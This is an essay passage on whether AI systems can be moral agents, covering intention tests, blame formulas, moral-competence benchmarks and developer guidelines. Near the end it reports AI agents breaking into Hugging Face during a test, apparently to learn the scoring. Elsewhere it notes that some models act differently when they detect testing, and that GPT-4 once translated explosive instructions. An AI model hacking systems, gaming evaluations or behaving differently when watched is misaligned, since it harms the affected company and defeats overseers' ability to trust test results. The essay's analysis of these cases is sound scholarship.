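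To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker so you can write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either. A popular theory defines a desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. If that theory is right, the robot can have desires.

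The robot has to understand moral concepts such as wrongness and pain, and apply them to new cases. Semler thinks it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would not know what pain feels like, but a blind person can have the concept of red without knowing what red looks like.

Suppose the robot can take a short route that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, it has to notice the danger to the bystander, treat this as a reason against the short route, and take the longer one because of it. If the road had been clear, it would have taken the short route. Humans often notice pain by feeling for the person who is suffering, but they can also learn of it from a description or from physical signs, and so could the robot.

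Semler describes moral understanding using Hills's six abilities, such as explaining why an act is wrong and applying that explanation to a similar case. None of the six seems to require any particular feeling.

She concludes that an AI system could be a moral agent, not that any existing one is. She says that cash machines and simple chatbots are not moral agents. She accepts that her argument won't convince people who, like Strawson, give emotions a central place in moral responsibility.

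### Knowing about pain without feeling it

People can understand the moral importance of many things they have not experienced. Semler points out that someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. We can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we can't imagine what pain is like for it.

Everyone in these examples has felt something, though. Véliz could say that we understand the octopus's suffering because we have been in pain ourselves and assume that the octopus feels something similar. Semler admits that her examples don't rule this out, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks her opponents have to explain why a little experience would make such a difference. It would be odd if stubbing a toe once could help someone understand another person's grief, but reading everything people have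 written about grief could not.

Her opponents might answer that the robot could know only on other people's authority that pain is bad, like the shop assistant who pays the child because a friend tells her to. The robot could explain that pain is bad because people want it to stop, but people also want hiccups to stop. Torture is worse than hiccups partly because of how it feels, and the robot would have to take our word for that.

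A robot that can't feel pain could still learn a great deal about different pains from what people will give up to avoid each of them. This method would fail when people's behaviour doesn't reflect their pain, for example when a drug has paralysed a patient during surgery without making her unconscious. But a conscious anaesthetist can't feel the patient's pain either, and has to rely on measurements and earlier patients' reports. The robot could use the same evidence to work out that it ought to stop the operation.

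Semler therefore seems right that knowing about pain could be enough for the robot to have obligations, but it is less clear that this knowledge would be enough for full blame. Levy argued that psychopaths deserve less blame because they see their victims' pain as just another fact, and this argument applies at least as strongly to a robot that has never felt anything. The robot might be a moral agent and still deserve less blame than an ordinary person for the same act.

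### Whether caring needs feeling

Even if the robot knows that pain is bad, it may not care. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that we have to feel moved by a reason. Semler agrees that moral agents need motivation, but thinks the robot could have it without feelings, because it could want other people to be well. It might even be less selfish than humans, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires.

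She points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for pleasure. If a man helps a stranger for the stranger's sake, he isn't doing it in the hope of feeling good. This is true, but it doesn't show that he could care about the stranger without feeling anything. A woman who visits a sick friend out of affection isn't trying to get a pleasant feeling, but her affection may itself be partly a feeling.

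Semler's reply therefore depends on the theory that defines desires by what they do. According to that theory, a robot could care about a child if it noticed when she was in danger, gave up its other goals to help her, and kept trying when its first attempt failed. Véliz would say that something could do all this without caring about the child. It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between them, because they agree about what the robot does.

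Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotions isn't enough for moral agency. But psychopaths also tend to lack a steady desire for other people to be well, which Semler's robot would have, so we can't tell from them whether the missing emotions or the missing desire is the problem.

In ordinary life the two usually go together, so our word "care" may not have a definite meaning for a being that has only the desire. If so, whether the robot "really" cares is partly a question about how we should extend the word. The answer still matters because it affects whether the robot's help would deserve moral credit.

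### What depends on the definition

Some of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about what machines can do and feel. The shop program that revises its own prices is a moral agent under Floridi and Sanders' definition but not under Himma's, even if all three agree on every fact about the program. Floridi and Sanders' definition might help a regulator decide which programs to monitor, but it wouldn't help a court decide whom to punish, because it doesn't cover who deserves punishment.

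Semler and Véliz, by contrast, both have responsibility in mind. They disagree about whether something that feels nothing could understand moral reasons and act on them.

Véliz also warns that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a real danger, but it doesn't show that algorithms aren't moral agents, because more than one party can be responsible for the same harm. If a shop owner orders his clerk to cheat children, the clerk's guilt doesn't excuse the owner.

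### Who is responsible when a machine does harm

If AI systems are amoral in the way that a shark is, they can do harm without doing wrong. Semler reports that Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think robots can't make moral decisions or act for reasons, because robots aren't conscious. Their 2017 chapter, "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", argues that moral prohibitions therefore don't apply to what a robot does, so it should act as a consequentialist would, even if consequentialism is false. For example, a person may have to refuse to kill one innocent person to save five, but if a robot kills the one, no agent has broken the prohibition on killing, and fewer people die.

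They accepted that it is sometimes *wrong to build* a robot that behaves this way, which makes the conclusion much less surprising. A surgeon who may not kill a patient for his organs also breaks a moral rule if he programs a robot to do it, even though the robot breaks none.

Robert Sparrow worried in "Killer Robots" (2007) that sometimes nobody could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. He imagined one that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. The officer sent it into battle but didn't choose the target. We can't punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought that someone must be responsible for deaths in a just war, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Andreas Matthias had called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap"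 in 2004. Purves and colleagues point out that there might also be a "merit gap", with nobody to praise when a weapon does especially well, though this seems much less worrying.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests making robots that respond to blame. A military robot has to distinguish soldiers from civilians and will sometimes get it wrong, so it would be useful if it could interpret people's blame and respond appropriately. This might make the robot safer, but if it only adjusts its behaviour, it is hard to see how blaming it differs from correcting a fault. Moor is content with correction, and thinks we could hold a robot causally responsible for what it does and repair or reprogram it.

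Others hold the people involved responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to Floridi and Sanders by distinguishing the user's view of a program from the designer's. If a fixed table of rules controls the program, a user may mistake it for a moral agent, but the designer can see that it isn't one and bears full responsibility for what it does. Véliz extends responsibility to those who commission, use, audit and supervise algorithms. Keshet also thinks responsibility for language models stays with people and institutions.

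The replies that hold people responsible are more convincing than Sparrow allowed. The driver who never had his brakes checked didn't choose to hit a child, but we hold him responsible for taking the risk. Suppose an officer knows that a weapon picks the wrong target in 5 per cent of attacks, and orders 200 attacks. He can't predict which attacks will go wrong, but he should expect about ten mistakes and has to justify accepting that number. If everyone took proper care and the risk was tiny, perhaps nobody is to blame for a death, as sometimes happens when a well-maintained lift fails. A court could still make the manufacturer pay compensation.

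Responsibility is harder to assign when hundreds of people helped build a system that learns, and none of them could have predicted what it did. Each may have made a small and reasonable decision. But somebody still decided to use an unpredictable system, and we can ask whether that was reasonable when lives depended on it. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey sees some value in trying to build robots that behave ethically, but she thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence.

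## Whether AI systems act for moral reasons: the evidence

Semler argued that a machine could in principle act from moral reasons. We can't find out whether any existing machine does just by asking it. Language models have learned from human writing how people justify themselves, so a model can give an excellent moral reason for an answer it reached in some other way. The fearful shopkeeper could do the same if a customer asked why he was so honest. We would learn more by watching what he does when honesty no longer protects his reputation. Researchers have tried to turn this idea into a test of what machines intend.

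### Securing the outcome in advance

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) assumes that an agent has beliefs about what causes what and prefers some outcomes to others. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if she would have acted differently if her act had made no difference to it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts this definition to AI systems. In one of its examples, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

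Let *a* be the act that the agent chose, *b* an alternative that she thought worse, and *o* an outcome of *a*. In the simplest case, she intends *o* if

EU(*b*, with *o* secured) ≥ EU(*a*)

where EU is expected utility, calculated in the same way as the expected values of the doctor's three drugs.

The definition distinguishes between the two bombers who attack a military facility next to a children's hospital. Suppose victory is worth 100 to each of them. Both regret the children's deaths, which count for −30, and flying the raid counts for −1. The raid is therefore worth 100 − 30 − 1 = 69 to each bomber. We now work out what staying at home would be worth if one of the raid's results were going to happen anyway.

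| What happens if he stays at home | Value to the tactical bomber | Value to the terror bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else destroys the facility | 100 | 0 |
| The children die from another cause | −30 | 70 |

The tactical bomber would stay at home if someone else were going to destroy the facility, because staying would give him 100 and flying would give him 69. If the children were going to die anyway, he would still fly. So he intends to destroy the facility, and the deaths are a side effect. The terror bomber expects the deaths to bring about the victory. If the children were going to die anyway, staying at home would give him 100 − 30 = 70, and he would have no reason to fly. He intends the deaths, although he regrets them as much as the tactical bomber does.

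This is the narrow sense of "intend" that most philosophers now use, not Bentham's. Ward and colleagues imagine that Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. On their definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car. They note that the legal notion of indirect intent does cover side effects that are almost certain. If an AI system did what Bob did, a test for bad intentions based on their definition would not count the loss of Alice's car against it.

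### What the definition leaves open

The simple version gives the wrong answer when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were going to die anyway, and vice versa, so the simple version implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

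The answer can also depend on which alternative we compare the action with. Daniel, a philanthropist, can pay for 5 schools and 4 clinics, pay for 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each building is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs him 1 to run. He chooses the first, for a net value of 8. If he could have the 5 schools anyway, he would switch to the second programme and end up with 5 schools and 5 clinics, for a net value of 9. If we compare the two programmes, then, he seems to intend only the schools. If we compare the first programme with doing nothing, he would lose interest only if he already had both the schools and the clinics, so he intends both. The second answer is better, but the formula doesn't determine which comparison to make.

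What counts as intended also depends on which events we list separately. In the Loop case, the trolley would kill five people if one man's body didn't stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that someone who switches the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if we list the two as separate events, but intends the death if we list them as one. They think the second description suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

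This is Bennett's problem of closeness again. By the definition, the terror bomber intended the deaths because the example assumed that the deaths themselves cause the victory. Suppose we instead describe the explosion as causing two separate events, the children's deaths and their *seeming* dead, and say that only their seeming dead frightens the government. Then he no longer intends the deaths. To apply the definition, we have to state exactly what we think the bomber believes, which is useful, but we can't use it to decide which description of his plan is right.

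Ward and colleagues corrected a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. Suppose a video app selects whatever will keep people watching, and the best result for it is a user falling asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the app intends this, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its decision can affect.

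### Blame as a number

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. Let δ be how much more likely the agent's act made a bad outcome than some alternative would have. If the alternative would have cost her an extra *c*, her degree of blameworthiness compared with that alternative is

δ × (N − c) ÷ N

where N sets how far we let costs excuse people. Suppose someone's act makes a death certain, and the alternative would have lowered the probability to 0.2. Then δ is 0.8. If the alternative costs nothing extra, her degree of blame is 0.8. If it costs 5 and N is 10, it falls to 0.4.

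The formula can use the probabilities the agent *should* have believed. A doctor who never read the warning about a drug can't excuse himself by saying he thought it was safe. The two drivers who didn't have their brakes checked would get the same score, even if only one hit a child.

Praise works differently in their account, because an agent gets none for a good outcome she didn't intend. This is plausible as a claim about what people deserve, but the research that Kupfer and colleagues reviewed suggests that people are less strict about praise in practice.

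### Trying the test on a language model

Nobody can look up a language model's preferences to do these calculations, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions give the same answers for a system that always does what is best by its own preferences, however its surroundings change, and that switches to another act only when it gains by doing so.

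Other researchers had already run a similar experiment with a video game called CoinRun. An AI system learned to play levels in which the coin was always at the far right, so its training record, like the clerk's at the till, fitted more than one rule. It could have been going for the coin or just running to the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the system, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. By Ward and colleagues' test, it had never intended to get the coin.

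Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help. In another conversation, they told it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. If he mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting.

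In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive in English. Or perhaps naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

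Adding a sentence to secure an outcome also changes the question's wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions are highly sensitive even to changes such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Since new labels can change an answer without showing that the model has intentions about the labels, one changed reply is weak evidence of intention. A better test would secure the same outcome in many different wordings.

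A system could also pass a much better test and still have intentions only in a very weak sense. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, though they think it suits some better than others. A thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm, whatever has warmed it, so by their definition it intends to warm the room.

To learn whether an agent acts for *moral* reasons, we would have to guarantee the relevant outcome whatever the agent does. For the fair shopkeeper and the fearful one, that outcome is a good reputation. Some language models behave differently when they classify a situation as a test, so we can't tell from a good test record which shopkeeper a model resembles.

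### Good answers and good reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them *because of* morally relevant considerations. Competence in this sense is close to what Markovits requires for moral credit.

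The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the roadmap, discussed it with UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Recent studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, and even to that of the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist. May said that "you can perform well but not understand," and he thinks some researchers have been too quick to infer that the models have moral expertise.

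Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence, the first of which they call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data probably includes hundreds of discussions of the trolley problem, so a sensible answer to it is weak evidence of reasoning. Haas and colleagues want new questions that cannot have appeared in any model's training data, designed so that the answer a model would guess is wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

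The second difficulty is that moral questions involve many interacting considerations. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose changing the details of a case one at a time, some relevant and others not. A competent model should change its answer when the surprise party is added but not when the day changes. They also want evaluators to repeat each question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

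The third problem is pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, and researchers may have to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* emphasises that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may have no stable one of its own. This is a version of Keshet's complaint that language models don't commit themselves to anything. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly takes the facsimile problem to be that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

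In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) objected that most existing tests of AI moral reasoning use ready-made stories that point out the morally important facts. They scored models on whether they could find those facts, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgement, and notice when they needed more information. On standard stories, the models generally did better than people with no training in ethics. But when the researchers hid the important facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people.

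The second result is more informative. A shop assistant who is told that a child is being cheated may be able to explain why that is wrong, yet not notice when it happens at the next till. The result dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Given how many studies exist, there is surprisingly little evidence of this sort. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the studies put too much weight on models' verdicts and too little on the quality of their reasoning.

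May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. The roadmap supports a weaker conclusion about current systems, because if there is no good test for moral competence, nobody has shown whether they have it.

### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked whether the moral reasons models give have much to do with their choices. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise and a case of stolen food. They prompted the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses. Other AI models then sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the first two stages, people think about punishment and their own interests. At the next two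 they think about other people's expectations and about rules, and at the last two about general moral principles.

Their ten analyses compared the stages across model sizes, ways of asking and dilemmas, and with those of human adults. They also compared stated reasons with chosen actions, examined the vocabulary and quality of the responses, and tried to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training. The last two tested for thresholds in models' abilities and for orderly progress from stage to stage.

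The models reasoned at stage 5 or 6 in 86 per cent of responses, compared with about 20 per cent for people, who are most often at stage 4. The models' average stage was 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for the stolen food. Model size made only a small difference, and the way of asking made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like morally mature people without the development that such talk normally reflects.

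The comparison of models' reasons with their actions is the most relevant to whether they act for moral reasons. In most models, the reasons and actions broadly matched, but some models gave high-minded reasons while choosing actions that Kasat and colleagues thought fitted stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in three mid-sized models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, which both had extra training in reasoning.

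If a model's choice doesn't fit the reason it gives, that is some evidence that the reason didn't produce the choice. But it is hard to say which of Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning a choice belongs to, because the same choice can be made for different reasons. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. He might steal it because her life matters more than property, or because he would be lonely without her. Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave, not in which option they picked. People also often give noble reasons for choices they made on other grounds, and we don't conclude that they are incapable of moral judgement.

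Kasat and colleagues also argue that a system which reasons at the same stage about such different problems isn't really responding to the problems. This doesn't follow, because someone who thinks in terms of moral principles will score 5 or 6 on every dilemma even if they apply one principle to the promise and another to the trolley. To find out whether the models ignored the differences between the cases, we would have to look at what they said about each, as the roadmap recommends.

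The study has other limits, and its authors acknowledge several. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and such answers tend to sound like Kohlberg's top stages, so the high scores may reflect the scoring system as much as the models. The judges were AI models with similar training, and the authors say that future work should check the scores against human ones. They offer partial reassurance by saying that a model specialised in writing code had less moral training and scored lower. But that model averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 averaged by Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size from the same developer. They also report inconsistent figures for how far each model differs from people. The study gives good evidence that models favour the language of principle, but only weak evidence about why they act as they do.

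### Moral concepts inside the models

Some researchers study what happens inside models instead of relying on their answers. At each stage of processing, a model represents the text it is given as a long list of numbers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied these lists in 14 models, using a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

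To look for fairness, for example, they gave a model short stories about unfair acts and other stories for comparison. They averaged the lists of numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average for the fairness stories − average for the comparison stories

The result, v, is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. If the model represents fairness along this direction, a new text about fairness should move its state further along v than a text about something else. Yu and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and found that the models distinguished the concerns in much the way people do. The pattern was already present in models trained only to predict text, and later training changed parts of it.

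They then added a multiple of v to a model's state while it was working. This changed its moral answers in predictable ways.

Finding a concept inside a model doesn't by itself show that the model uses it. An engineer might be able to work out from a till's memory which customers were children, because children tend to buy sweets after school, but the till doesn't use this information. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same general point, and adds that a model might use the information, but not in a robust or morally appropriate way.

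The second experiment partly answers this objection, because it shows that changing the representation changes the answers. But it doesn't show that the representation produces the answers when nobody has altered it.

If further research showed that these representations normally shape models' answers, we would know that the models can apply moral concepts, which Semler thinks a moral agent must be able to do. We still wouldn't know whether they act for moral reasons. A con man needs an accurate idea of what his victims will think unfair, and he uses it to avoid arousing their suspicion. Yu and colleagues compared moral concerns with social conventions, as Turiel did, but a psychopath may be able to draw that distinction without being moved by it, and so may a model. Better evidence would show that a model pays the child because it represents the money as hers, and that it would still pay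 her if researchers removed any sign that someone was watching.

### What developers say they want

Developers could train a model to follow rules, like the clerk, or to use its judgement, like the fair shopkeeper. Anthropic generally favours judgement in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It explains its reasons for most of what it asks and sets a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping people make weapons capable of mass casualties. For now, it also asks the models to prioritise not undermining human oversight, even over their wider ethical views.

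OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products with the models, then those of users. Developers and users can't override the most important rules, though they can change other instructions that are set as defaults. But OpenAI also expects models to consider what people mean by their instructions rather than follow them mechanically, so the two companies differ mostly in emphasis.

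A model with good judgement could act well in the cases where, according to McDowell and Dancy, any rulebook gives the wrong answer. But it is easier to check whether a model has followed rules than whether it has judged well, and a model with poor judgement may do less harm if it sticks to rules.

Neither document is evidence of what training has achieved. Parents who train their daughter to share her toys may find that she shares only when they are in the room. A document that explains moral reasons may even make the facsimile problem worse, because a model trained on it will be good at giving those reasons whether or not it acts on them.

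### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI test of their ability to attack computer systems. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' aims and, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

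In terms of the counterfactual test, METR's judgement implies that the agents would have had much less reason to attack if they had already known how the scoring worked, and that giving them the answers would have made less difference. One incident can't establish this as firmly as repeated experiments could. The judgement is also less reliable if it relies on the agents' own explanations, because models may give reasons they didn't act on.

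The first of the three questions about the shopkeepers was whether the act was permissible. If a person broke into a company's systems to find out how a test was marked, he would act impermissibly, and it would hardly matter whether he wanted the answers or was only curious. Thomson and Scanlon would expect this, since they think the company's claim to be left alone doesn't depend on the intruder's aims. Defenders of double effect can agree, because neither aim comes close to justifying the break-in. Whether the AI agents acted impermissibly depends on whether they could recognise a moral demand at all.

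A human intruder who wanted only to understand the scoring would probably seem less wicked than one who wanted to damage the company. He would still deserve blame, because he could have respected the company's claim without giving up much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would give the agents a high blame score for the same reason, but applying it to them assumes that they can be blamed. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This does not show that the others held back on principle, since an agent might also have stayed out because it was busy with something else.

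Whether the agents were moral agents depends on the definition. By Floridi and Sanders' definition, they were evil if the threshold for good behaviour includes not breaking into other people's computers. Semler's definition requires that they could understand why the break-in was wrong and hold back for that reason. The attack doesn't show whether they could, because people often do things they understand are wrong. If the agents lacked that ability, they were amoral in the way a shark is, and any wrongdoing was by people. We can ask what those who ran the test had reason to expect and what precautions they took, as we would ask of an officer who sends an unreliable weapon into battle.

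The agents' aims matter to these people even if the agents deserve no blame. If METR is right, storing the answers more securely would do little to prevent another attack of this kind.
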